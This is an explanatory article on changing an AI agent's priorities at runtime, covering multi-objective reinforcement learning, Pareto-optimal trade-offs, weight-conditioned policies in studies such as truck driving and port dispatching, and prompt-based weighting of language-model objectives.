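# Changing an AI agent's priorities while it is running

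## What does it mean to change an agent's priorities while it runs?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions one after another to pursue a goal. Most practical tasks involve several goals. A reservoir operator wants electricity from the dam, water for farmers and a low risk of floods, and a doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. Each thing the agent is scored on is an *objective*. Objectives often conflict, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. For instance, holding back water for the irrigation season makes a flood more likely.

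An engineer usually sets an agent's priorities before it runs. The engineer uses a formula to combine all the objectives into one number, trains the agent to maximise that number, and adjusts the formula until the agent's behaviour is acceptable. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that this leaves the engineer guessing at somebody else's preferences, such as those of a government that owns a reservoir. They add that people change their minds, and that an agent built around one fixed formula then needs retraining.

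Changing an agent's priorities while it runs means that the decision-maker, the person entitled to set those priorities, alters the relative importance of the objectives or picks another trade-off between them after training has ended. The agent's behaviour then changes without further training. The environment, the objectives and the way each objective is scored stay the same. Adapting to changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a road closing or a machine wearing out, is a separate problem.

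### An agent with several objectives

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions and a transition function *T* that gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. It also has a probability distribution *μ* over starting states, a discount factor *γ* that reduces the weight of later rewards, and a reward function *R*. A *multi-objective* Markov decision process, ⟨*S, A, T, γ, μ,* **R**⟩, differs only in its reward function **R**, which returns a list of numbers after each step, one for each of two or more objectives.

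Suppose a program assigns parcels to couriers. A state describes where the couriers are, which parcels are waiting and how much charge the vehicles have left. Each action assigns a parcel to a courier. The reward is a pair of numbers, one for punctuality and one for energy.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions: for every state it gives the probability of each action. Its *return vector* is the total score it can be expected to earn, listed separately for each objective:

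**V**(π) = E[ **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + … ]

Here **r**₁, **r**₂ and so on are the reward lists from successive steps, and the sum adds each objective's rewards separately. An undiscounted total is enough for a task with a fixed end, such as one working shift.

An agent with a single objective can rank any two policies by their totals. With two objectives this isn't always possible, because one policy may deliver more punctually while another saves more energy. A policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and the return vectors of all such policies form the *Pareto front*, the best available trade-offs.

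Choosing among these takes a further judgement about what matters. *Scalarisation* is any rule that turns a return vector into one number, and the simplest is the weighted sum:

**w** · **V**(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …

The *weights* w₁, w₂ and so on are positive and add up to 1. Each weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to the total.

Some researchers doubt that any of this machinery is necessary. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising a single running total of reward can express everything we mean by a goal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) works out when the doubt is justified. If the weights are known in advance, never change and enter as a weighted sum, then weighting each step's reward and adding up gives the same answer as adding up first and weighting afterwards,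 so the problem reduces to an ordinary single-objective one. This reduction fails if people cannot put their preferences into numbers, if the scalarisation is not a weighted sum, or if nobody knows the weights at training time, which includes every case in which the weights will change later.

### Four courier schedules

Suppose the parcel program can choose among four schedules, each a policy for a full shift. The scores for on-time delivery and energy saved are invented, and higher is better on both. The weight on delivery is *w*, and the weight on energy saved is 1 − *w*.

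| Schedule | Delivery | Energy saved | Weighted sum | At *w* = 0.2 | At *w* = 0.5 | At *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8*w* | 3.6 | 6.0 | **8.4** |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2*w* | 6.4 | **7.0** | 7.6 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 7 − 2*w* | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 9 − 6*w* | **7.8** | 6.0 | 4.2 |

All four are Pareto-optimal, because each row of the table scores lower on delivery and higher on energy than the row above. But the weighted sum selects only three of them. D and B tie at *w* = 0.375, where 9 − 6*w* = 6 + 2*w*, and B and A tie at *w* = 2/3, where 6 + 2*w* = 2 + 8*w*. So D has the highest score below 0.375, B between 0.375 and 2/3, and A above 2/3.

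Each threshold corresponds to an exchange rate between delivery and energy. Moving from A to B gives up 2 points of delivery to gain 4 of energy. That is worth doing only if a point of delivery counts for less than two points of energy, which is the case when *w* is below 0.667.

Changing the weights may not change what the agent does. Lowering *w* from 0.65 to 0.40 leaves the couriers on schedule B, whereas lowering it from 0.70 to 0.65 moves them from A to B. Hayes and colleagues note more generally that outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power output will not necessarily double the power. The effect of a given weight also depends on the units. If the company recorded energy in units half as large, every energy score would double, and the two thresholds would move to about 0.545 and 0.8. A weight of 0.6 would still select B, but a weight of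 0.5 would select D instead of B.

Schedule C beats D only when *w* is above 0.5 and beats B only when *w* is below 0.25, so no weight makes it the best schedule. On a graph with delivery on the horizontal axis and energy on the vertical axis, C lies below the straight line joining B and D. At C's delivery score of 5, the line is at an energy score of 7.8, while C scores only 7. A *supported* policy is a Pareto-optimal policy that some choice of weights would select. A, B and D are supported, but C is not.

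Someone may still have a good reason to want C. If a contract requires an energy score of at least 7, only C and D qualify, and C is far better on delivery. Roijers and colleagues give a similar case from mining, where one site yields only one mineral, another yields only a different one, and a third yields both in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no set of prices makes it the most valuable.

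Other scalarisations can reach such policies. The Tchebycheff rule starts from an ideal point, here (10, 9), the best score on each objective. It measures how far each schedule falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight and picks the schedule whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weight 2/7 on delivery and 5/7 on energy, the largest shortfalls are 5 for A, 2.14 for B, 1.43 for C and 2 for D, and the rule picks C. (The full version adds a very small correction, which changes nothing here.)

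Mixing policies is another way around the gap. A company that ran B on half its shifts and D on the other half would average 5.5 on delivery and 7.5 on energy, better than C on both. Hayes and colleagues report that if random mixtures are allowed, then for every point on the Pareto front, some mixture of supported policies is at least as good. A good average suits a company with a yearly energy target, but not one that needs at least 5 on delivery in every shift, since D scores only 3. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, who can accept a good average if the employer is flexible but not if the employer fines each late arrival.

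### Three moments at which preferences can enter

A decision-maker can state preferences before training, after training or during use.

*Before training*, the decision-maker gives the weights, and the system learns one policy to suit them. This takes little compute but requires the most from the person. *Proposition of the Interactive Pareto Iterated Local Search Procedure* (2008), a paper on planning problems with several objectives, notes that such methods need comparatively detailed information about preferences at the start. The person has to weigh hypothetical trade-offs without having seen what is achievable. In the courier example, they would have to choose a value for *w* without seeing the table.

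*After training*, the decision-maker picks one of a set of policies the system has already produced. In the example, the dispatcher sees the four schedules and chooses one. Roijers and colleagues regard this as easier for people than putting values on hypothetical alternatives. It takes more computation, and most of the policies will never be used. The set can also be too large to look through, as *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) points out. The same paper questions whether a single choice at the end can satisfy a decision-maker whose requirements change.

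*During use*, the choice of priorities stays open while the agent works. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes the advantage of holding several policies: if the user changes, or the same user's preferences change, the system can identify a suitable policy at once. The method is often the same as for a choice after training, except that the choice can be made again.

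Real systems do not always fit one moment. Hayes and colleagues list six scenarios. In one, the agent asks the user to rank possible solutions while it is still learning, which falls between the first two moments. In another, called "review and adjust", the user picks a policy from a finished set and can revise that choice before the agent carries out the policy.

A change made during use can come between tasks or in the middle of one. A change *between tasks* takes effect when the next task starts. If a dispatcher runs schedule A on Monday and B on Tuesday, the table gives the expected scores for both days. A *mid-run change* comes after the agent has begun a task and before it has finished. If the dispatcher switches from A to B at noon, the morning's parcels have already gone out, the batteries have lost charge and the vans are where schedule A left them. The table covers only full shifts,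 so it can't be used to predict what the day will earn.

Hayes and colleagues give a long-term example from military purchasing, where governments order equipment years ahead and then change priorities, perhaps after an election. Each switch can bring financial penalties, extra training costs and a period in which the forces are out of balance. Vamplew and colleagues describe a smaller example, an agent built by Harland and colleagues in 2023 that can change its priorities while it runs. It watches a person's reaction after each of its actions. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its model of what the person wants and selects another policy to match. The agent bases its new priorities on its own estimate of the person's mood, so the person influences them but does not set them directly.

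The word "dynamic" can be confusing in this field. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses it for weights that an algorithm adjusts *during training*. The algorithm gives more weight to objectives on which the model still has much to learn and that help progress on the others. This part of the method assumes no human preferences. It is meant to improve training, and it gives the eventual user nothing to adjust.

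### Where the idea comes from

Letting a person adjust trade-offs along the way, instead of fixing them beforehand, is an idea older than modern machine learning. It took shape in operations research, which applies mathematics to planning problems such as production and transport. In 1971, *Linear programming with multiple objective functions*, by Benayoun, de Montgolfier and colleagues, described the "step method", or STEM. The method seeks a best compromise rather than an optimum, and it doesn't fix a weighted sum of the objectives in advance. The computer offers a compromise solution, the decision-maker says which objectives may get somewhat worse, and the computer searches again within the narrower range.

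Others soon asked the person different kinds of questions. In the method of Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, described in *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* (1972), the person answers questions about small local trade-offs, and the search moves in the direction the answers suggest. Its worked example was the running of a university department. In a method by Zionts and Wallenius (1976), the person compares alternatives in pairs, and the algorithm computes weights that fit the answers. *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* reports a laboratory experiment in which business students and industrial managers used STEM, the Geoffrion method and simple trial and error to plan production, stocks and labour for a fictitious company.

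According to *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011), interactive methods treat a decision-maker's stated preferences as incomplete and possibly mistaken, so the person explores the options and revises those preferences. The drawback is that the person has to be present while the search runs.

These methods are still in use, sometimes in settings very similar to the four schedules. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) applies one to past courier-assignment problems from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com, using a language model to translate the user's requests into weights, targets or limits for the optimiser.

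All of this concerns the search for a plan, when the person can change direction freely because nothing has yet been carried out. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent acts step by step. The multi-objective Markov decision process dates back at least to White and Kim in 1980. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) credit Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) with introducing the case in which the weights change over time. They give the example of fuel, where a quicker journey may no longer be worth the extra consumption if the price rises.

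### Why retraining for each new preference is slow

A single-objective agent learns one number for each option, which combines the option's scores using the weights the agent trained with. Suppose an agent trained with *w* = 0.8 values schedule A at 8.4 and schedule B at 7.6. If the dispatcher lowers *w* to 0.5, the correct values become 6 and 7, and the agent should switch to B. It cannot work this out from its stored values, because many pairs of scores give 8.4 under the old weights, including (10, 2) and (8, 10). The agent has to go back to the task and estimate the values again.

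An agent that has been following A has also seen mostly situations that A leads to, so it has learned little about how to carry out B well. Until it adapts, it behaves worse than it could or has to come out of service. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system whose pollution costs depend on permits with a fluctuating market price. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible for a complex network.

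Natarajan and Tadepalli reduced the amount of relearning by saving old policies. When the weights change, their system stores the current policy with its return vector, finds the stored policy that scores best under the new weights, and continues learning from there. This worked much better than starting from scratch, but their method relied on tables, which suit only small problems.

Abels and colleagues measured how much performance an agent loses while relearning in a larger simulated task, Minecart. The agent drives a cart using raw images as input, collects two kinds of ore and sells them while trying to save fuel. The weights represent how much each ore and the fuel are worth. A baseline network trained only on the current weights. The researchers measured *regret*, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the one the agent earned, so lower is better. When the weights jumped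 to random new values every 50,000 steps, the baseline lost performance after each jump, and its regret averaged 0.324 per episode. A network that received the weights as an extra input, with the same kind of memory for past experience, averaged 0.253.

When the weights drifted continually towards new targets, each reached over ten episodes, the baseline failed in a different way. It stopped adapting and settled on a single policy for all weights. Its regret over the last 250,000 steps was 0.258, against 0.069 for the network that took the weights as input. These results come from one simulated game with a modest network, and the exact gap would differ elsewhere. But the cause is general. If priorities change faster than an agent can relearn, retraining never catches up, so the agent needs to have policies for other trade-offs available beforehand.

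## How can one agent keep many trade-offs ready without retraining?

Engineers can prepare for weights they do not yet know in two ways. They can train a separate policy for each of several trade-offs, store them all, and look up the best one when the weights change. Or they can train a *conditioned policy*, a single model that takes the weights, or in one method a desired return, as an extra input. Either way, nearly all the computation happens in training, and changing priorities later takes a fraction of a second.

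### Storing a set of policies

To choose among stored policies, a program needs only their return vectors and the new weights. It runs the policy with the highest weighted sum. Of the four courier schedules in the previous section, only A, B and D need storing, because the program would not choose C under any weights. These three form a *convex coverage set*, a collection that holds a best policy for every possible choice of weights.

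Finding the set of policies to store is harder. Training at evenly spaced weights often produces the same policy repeatedly, and it can still miss a policy that is best only within a narrow range. Optimistic linear support instead chooses the weights one at a time. With two objectives, each policy's weighted sum is a straight line when plotted against *w*, and the best total the stored set can offer is the upper edge of these lines. The edge bends at the *corner weights*, where one policy takes over from another. The best total that any policy could achieve is also an upper edge of straight lines, so it can only curve upwards. Between two neighbouring corners, the gap between the stored set's straight edge and this upward curve is therefore widest at one of the two corners. If the set lacks a better policy, training at the corners will reveal it.

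In the courier example, training at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1 produces D and A. Their lines cross at *w* = 0.5, where both score 6. Training there produces B, which scores 7 and joins the set. The new crossings are at 0.375 and 2/3, the two thresholds from the previous section. Training at those weights finds no better policy, so the search stops after five runs. A grid in steps of 0.1 would have taken eleven runs and would not have ruled out another policy being best between two grid points. The guarantee assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weights, which reinforcement learning often fails to do on large tasks.

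Abels and colleagues have a different objection to preparing a full set. When weights drift from day to day, there is often no time to learn the whole set first, and much of the training goes to weights that may never be used. They wanted an agent that learns as it works and remembers what it learned under earlier weights.

### One network that takes the weights as input

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is the return to expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. An agent with several objectives can learn a list of Q-values, one per objective, written **Q**(*s, a*). In the network that Abels and colleagues built, the first layers turn the camera image into a set of features. The weights enter after that, and the output is a list of Q-values for every action. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted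 sum:

*a* = argmax over *a* of **w** · **Q**(*s, a*; **w**)

The weights appear twice in this formula. The second **w** is needed because an action's return depends on what the agent does next. For example, the energy a van will use after turning north depends on whether it then hurries or saves its battery, so even the unweighted predictions change with the priorities.

The agent learns from its own experience, which it stores in a *replay memory* as steps (*s, a,* **r**, *s′*): the state, the action, the list of rewards and the state that followed. For any weights **w**, a stored step yields a target for the network:

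**y** = **r** + γ **Q**(*s′, a\**; **w**), where *a\** is the action with the highest **w** · **Q**(*s′, a*; **w**)

Training moves the prediction **Q**(*s, a*; **w**) towards **y**. Given the action, the outcome stored in each step doesn't depend on the weights in force at the time, because the agent records the rewards before weighting them. The training program can therefore take a step recorded while the agent was prioritizing fuel, relabel it with other weights, and use it to train the agent to prioritize speed. Abels and colleagues use each sampled step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those the agent met earlier. The first update lets the agent adapt quickly. The second keeps it from forgetting the policies it learned for other weights, which may happen if it trains only on the current ones.

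Relabelling can't supply steps that never happened. An agent that has spent a long time saving fuel has few records of fast driving, and a standard memory discards its oldest records first. A larger memory only delays the problem, since the useful records may still be discarded or vastly outnumbered. Abels and colleagues propose *diverse experience replay*, which adds a second memory. When an old episode leaves the ordinary memory, the program compares its return vector with those in the second memory and keeps the episode only if it makes that collection more varied. It keeps or drops whole episodes because a missing step in the middle would prevent a late reward from being traced back to earlier actions. In Minecart, their mining game, seven regions of the weight space each have a different best policy, so the memory has to cover quite different ways of driving.

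### Envelope Q-learning

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) aims to fix a flaw in the target above, which can miss a better plan that the network has already found. Suppose that in some state the network's best prediction for weights (0.6, 0.4) is a return of (8, 6), while for weights (0.5, 0.5) it still predicts (10, 2). Under equal weights the first return is worth 7 and the second only 6, but the update for equal weights misses the better plan because it uses only predictions made for equal weights.

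Their *envelope* update searches over weights as well as actions:

**y** = **r** + γ **Q**(*s′, a\**; **w\***), where (*a\**, **w\***) is the pair with the highest **w** · **Q**(*s′, a*; **w′**) over all *a* and **w′**

The search scores predictions with the current weights **w**, but it can use predictions made for any weights **w′**. In the example, it uses (8, 6) immediately. Yang and colleagues prove that applying this rule repeatedly makes the predictions converge to ones that are optimal for every **w**, and that each application multiplies the error by at most γ. The proof covers only the exact rule, which a real program has to approximate because no computer can search all possible weights at every step.

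The program therefore draws a batch of stored steps and a batch of random weights, and relabels every step with every weight. For instance, 256 steps and 32 weights give 8,192 targets. The search for **w\*** covers only the 32 weights in the batch. Training also gradually shifts from one measure of error to another. The first compares the whole predicted list with the target list, and the second compares only their weighted sums. Yang and colleagues use both because the first alone is hard to minimise when there are many distinct best policies, and the second pulls the network towards better totals.

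They tested the method on four tasks, mainly against a network similar to the one from Abels and colleagues, with the same kind of diverse memory. In one task, the agent walks down a binary tree to one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. On a measure of how completely and exactly an agent recovers the best policies, where 1 is perfect, the envelope method scored 0.987 and the comparison network scored 0.914. The envelope method's weighted return fell short of the best possible by 0.6% on average, compared with 1.6% for the other network. In a restaurant-booking task that trades success against brevity, the envelope method's average weighted return over 5,000 test dialogues was 2.65, against 2.38. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, it was 321 against 163, but the results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 147 and 78.

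These tasks favour methods based on weighted sums. In the fruit tree task, every fruit is the best choice for some weights, and in a treasure-hunting task the researchers adjusted the values so that the front had no hollows. The scores therefore measure only how well the network recovers supported policies. The test weights were drawn at random, not chosen by users.

The program can also use the same network to infer the weights behind a single overall score. It leaves the network unchanged, tries different weights and keeps those that earn the highest score. When only protein counted in the fruit tree, it put a weight of 0.96 on protein after 15 episodes. It did less well in the Mario game, where after 100 episodes the largest weight fell on the right objective in three of five variants. In one of the other two, only time counted, but the program gave the largest weight to staying alive.

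### Asking for a result instead of setting weights

A network that maximises a weighted sum cannot produce schedule C at any setting, and some users would not accept a mix of B and D. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of a hydroelectric plant whose operator will not accept a policy that might empty the reservoir, however good its average performance.

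Their network takes a desired return vector as input instead of weights, along with the number of steps in which to earn it. A dispatcher could directly request C's scores, 5 on delivery and 7 on energy. The network outputs a confidence score for each action, which estimates whether that action leads to the requested result.

The training data come from the agent's own episodes, the first few of which are random. For example, if an episode has three steps with rewards (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), then without discounting the agent earned (3, 3) over all three steps, (2, 3) over the last two, and (2, 1) on the last. Each step becomes a training example. The input is the state, the reward still to be earned and the number of steps left, and the correct answer is the action the agent took. This is relabelling again, but with the result the agent achieved instead of new weights. It turns the problem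 into ordinary classification, where the correct answers stay fixed. In Q-learning, the targets depend on the network's own predictions and move as it learns, which can make training unstable.

The agent then aims for better returns, records what it gets and retrains. To stop the network from specialising in one kind of result, the program limits the size of the collection of recorded examples and prunes it to keep examples from different parts of the space of returns.

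The approach has two weaknesses. If someone requests a return that no policy can achieve, such as 10 on delivery and 9 on energy, the network has no example to follow and its behaviour is hard to predict. The person therefore has to know roughly where the Pareto front lies, whereas any set of weights is a valid request. The training data can also include reckless actions that succeeded by chance, which the network learns as ways to earn a high return even though they might fail the next time.

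### A truck on a simulated motorway

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) describes a conditioned policy trained to drive a 44-tonne truck along three kilometres of simulated three-lane motorway. Once a second, or every four seconds during a lane change, the policy chooses among eight actions, such as driving 1 metre per second faster, leaving a longer gap or moving to the left lane. Conventional controllers do the steering and braking.

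The three objectives are safety, energy use and the driver's time, all measured in euros. Arriving earns 4.41 euros, a collision costs 1,000 euros, the driver costs 50 euros an hour, and electricity costs 0.50 euros per kilowatt-hour. Because the units are the same, giving the objectives equal weights means minimising the total cost, and an operator could represent a higher electricity price by raising the weight on energy.

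To choose the training weights, Pathare and colleagues adapted the corner-weight method above to a single network. In each of 100 rounds, the program estimates at which corner the policy could improve most and trains there for about half the time. It spends the other half on weights from earlier rounds so that the network does not forget them. The original method estimates the possible improvement from Q-values. The researchers had to use action probabilities instead because their learning algorithm does not produce Q-values, and they describe this substitution as heuristic.

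They then tested 500 evenly spaced weight settings, with five trips each, in no, medium and high traffic. On the empty road, 19 collision-free Pareto-optimal policies remained. Seventeen of them always reached the destination, at average speeds of 19 to 23 metres per second. The cheapest cost 3.74 euros, close to the 3.68 euros the researchers calculated by hand for the best constant speed. The gap was wider at higher speeds. The fastest policy averaged 23 metres per second and cost 4.15 euros, whereas the paper's cost formula gives about 3.68 euros for holding that speed. Pathare and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to small changes in speed, which use disproportionately more energy when the truck is going fast.

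The remaining two policies averaged less than 2 metres per second and never arrived. They are Pareto-optimal on the graph of driver cost against energy cost because a truck that barely moves uses almost no energy. An operator who put enough weight on energy could get such a truck. The graph also leaves out every policy that caused a collision, so it does not show which weight settings were dangerous. Whatever the weights, a fixed rule blocks lane changes when the gaps to other vehicles are too small. The researchers found fewer collision-free policies without this rule.

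The main comparisons were with this calculated optimum and another conditioned method, not with policies trained separately for each setting. The agent's cost per metre was lower than that of an earlier single-objective agent whose designers had tuned the weights by hand in a similar simulation. Training for 750,000 steps took about 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor. No driver or fleet operator used the system.

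### Trucks at a container port

*Preference-Agile Multi-Objective Optimization for Real-time Vehicle Dispatching*, by Jin, Zhao and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence on how a single conditioned policy compares with separately trained ones. Their system, PAMOO, assigns each idle truck at a container terminal to a quay crane. It aims to keep the cranes from standing idle and to reduce the distance trucks drive empty. Crane time matters most when the port is busy, because ships are waiting, while fuel and labour matter more in quiet periods, so the port would want to shift the weights on the two objectives during the day.

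When the researchers added the weights to the network's observations about queues and distances, its decisions hardly depended on them, and nearly all settings led to the same kind of schedule, which favoured the cranes. In the final design, a separate part of the network turns the weights into a list of 128 numbers and multiplies the corresponding list for each crane by it, so the weights scale every feature the decision uses.

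PAMOO uses the Tchebycheff rule, which can in principle reach unsupported policies. But it applies the rule to each step's rewards and adds up the results. Because the rule is not a weighted sum, this can rank policies differently from applying it to the whole shift's totals, so it is unclear whether PAMOO keeps that advantage.

In a simulation modelled on the Meishan terminal in Ningbo, China, with 28 cranes and 700 transport tasks, Jin and colleagues tested up to 101 weight settings. They also trained a separate network for each of 11 of these settings. The table shows the results for five of those 11, in minutes of idle time per crane and metres of empty driving per task. Lower is better for both.

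| Weight on crane time / empty driving | PAMOO: idle time | PAMOO: empty driving | Separate networks: idle time | Separate networks: empty driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 13.0 | 799 | 12.2 | 877 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 13.7 | 657 | 12.4 | 756 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 16.0 | 600 | 13.3 | 669 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 18.3 | 544 | 16.9 | 552 |
| 0.0 / 1.0 | 21.1 | 500 | 27.2 | 483 |

Jin and colleagues compare the two approaches by *hypervolume*, the area of the graph that a set of policies outperforms, so a larger area is better. The two are almost equal, at 0.784 for PAMOO and 0.786 for the separate networks, and PAMOO needed less than half as many training episodes. However, four of PAMOO's 11 schedules are worse on both objectives than one of the separately trained policies, while one of the separate policies is worse on both than one of PAMOO's. PAMOO also covers a narrower range, so a manager who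 wants to push one objective to its limit gets less from it. Its idle time changes by 8 minutes from one end of the dial to the other, compared with 15 for the separate networks.

Equal changes in a weight can also have unequal effects. Moving the weight on crane time from 1.0 to 0.7 changes PAMOO's idle time by 0.65 minutes, but moving it from 0.3 to 0 changes it by 2.72 minutes. The researchers therefore added a correction that looks up the two known policies on either side of the balance the user asked for and interpolates between their weights. This also raised the hypervolume slightly.

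The network did worse with weights it had not trained on. Jin and colleagues trained a version on only 11 weight settings and then tested it on 101. All 11 familiar settings produced policies that no other setting beat on both crane time and mileage, but only 29 of the 90 new settings did. For the other 61, the user could have improved both objectives by choosing a different setting of the same model. They suggest training on more settings and using a larger network.

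The paper describes PAMOO as letting users adjust priorities on the fly, but the reported tests ran in simulation without dispatchers.

### Robots that learn from recordings

The agents described so far learn by trial and error. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train an agent from recordings instead. (This is Zhanjiang Yang, not Runzhe Yang, who developed envelope Q-learning.) The recordings cover six tasks with simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. Five tasks have two objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency, and one has three. Each task has recordings made under 501 different weight settings.

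The policy is a generative model of the kind used to make images. It turns random noise into a short stretch of movement in ten steps. During training, the model receives the weights only some of the time. When the robot is in use, the model predicts movement both with and without the weights and amplifies the difference, which strengthens their effect. Training first uses most of the recordings, good and bad, and then only those on the best two fronts in the data. A third stage can adapt the model to new weights or a new robot with a small amount of extra data.

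The model also accepts short phrases, but a program generated these from the numerical weights using fixed templates. For example, a weight of 0.8 on speed became "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency". Removing the phrases changed the results only slightly on most tasks, whereas removing the numbers clearly worsened them.

To test unfamiliar weights, the researchers withheld 30% of the recordings, leaving gaps in the range of weights or cutting off its ends. The hypervolume improved on that of the previous best method of this kind in 30 of 36 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1%. The policies also covered the front more evenly, with a median improvement of 29%. The comparisons were with other methods that learn from recordings, and the tests involved no human users.

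An agent may follow unfamiliar weights poorly. The researchers score how well results match the requested balance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the result is at a right angle to the direction it should take. On the withheld weights, five of the six tasks scored between 0.85 and 0.99 without extra training. The two-objective version of the one-legged hopper scored 0.54, and extra training raised that only to 0.60. Its recordings also cover the narrowest range of the six, with the weight on the first objective staying between 0.32 and 0.56. It is unclear whether this caused the low score, but an operator who set that weight to 0.9 would be going well outside the data.

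### More objectives, more trade-offs

All these methods become harder to use as the number of objectives grows. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weights between two objectives, 66 ways for three and 3,003 for six, so a training program that draws weights at random visits any one region of this space less often. Reymond and colleagues point out that the set of Pareto-optimal policies can also grow exponentially. They argue that a single network works better than a stored set of policies because it can use the same experience to learn many trade-offs. The network still has to represent all of them, though.

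Searching at corner weights becomes difficult with only a few objectives. With three, the policies' lines become planes, and the program has to find the points where these planes meet. In their 2019 experiments, Yang and colleagues left one such method out of the fruit-tree and Mario tasks because they considered this calculation intractable for more than three objectives. Their own method did not have this limit, but it performed worse as the number of best policies rose. It was close to perfect with 32 fruits on the tree, but with 128 it recovered fewer of the best policies and fell further short of the best return. It still did better than the network it was compared with.

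## How can a language model's priorities be set when it is used?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. In the terms of the previous sections, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. The objectives are qualities of the finished answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty or brevity.

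### Why one blended reward fixes the compromise

After a model's initial training, developers usually shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score. They then train the language model to maximise

E[ r(*x, y*) − β log( π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ) ]

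Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and r the reward model's score. The second term penalises the model π for differing too much from π_ref, the version it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Developers can train a language model on two objectives by combining the scores of two reward models into a weighted total, but training then uses only that total. Like the single-objective agents described earlier, the model cannot work out from the total what suits a user with different weights, and it has no input for those weights. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, reflect only the blend the developer chose. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as committing the model to a single average preference.

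Some objectives also conflict during training. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and each objective has a direction in which a step would improve it most. If the steps for two objectives are equal in size and opposite in direction, and the objectives have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined step goes 0.4 of the way in the first objective's direction and makes the second worse. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to correct such steps without giving any objective more influence than its weight allows. The method produces a better compromise, but the developer still has to choose the weights before training.

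Researchers have tried three main ways to set a language model's priorities when it is used: writing the weight of each priority into the prompt, blending the parameters of several models, and adjusting the choice of tokens while the model writes.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

In Multi-Objective Control (MOC), He and colleagues train one model to read the weight of each objective from its prompt. A program puts the weights in front of the user's question, each after a marker that identifies its objective. This makes the model a conditioned policy, like those in the previous section. During training, the program draws questions at random and pairs each with one of eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The model answers, and a separate reward model scores the answer on each objective.

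The model learns to maximise a combination of two terms:

c₁ **p** · **J** − c₂ max(0, MSE(E[**R**], **p**) − φ)

The first term is the usual weighted sum, where **p** is the weights and **J** is the training objectives, one per reward model. The second term is a penalty for ignoring the weights. It is based on the mean squared difference between the weights and the average scores E[**R**], which are rescaled to a range similar to that of the weights. The penalty is the amount by which this difference exceeds a tolerance φ, set at 0.1. For example, if the weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the average scores are (0.8, 0.9), the difference is 0.245 and the penalty is 0.145. The weights therefore also act as targets, and the penalty can push down a score that is too high for its weight. At each step, the program recalculates c₁ and c₂, which add up to 1, looking for a change that improves both terms.

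He and colleagues tested MOC mainly on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the balance of scores followed the order of the weights, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. MOC scored 1.00 both for humour against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness. It also had the largest hypervolume, the measure from the previous section of the range of score combinations that a set of trade-offs outperforms.

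The penalty seems to matter a great deal. When He and colleagues removed it from a version based on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of the same size, Kendall's tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, reached a less favourable conclusion about prompts. They tested MOODPO, which also puts weights in the prompt but lacks the penalty, and found that its answers sometimes scored as well as those of any alternative but changed far less when the weights changed. The missing penalty may help explain this, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

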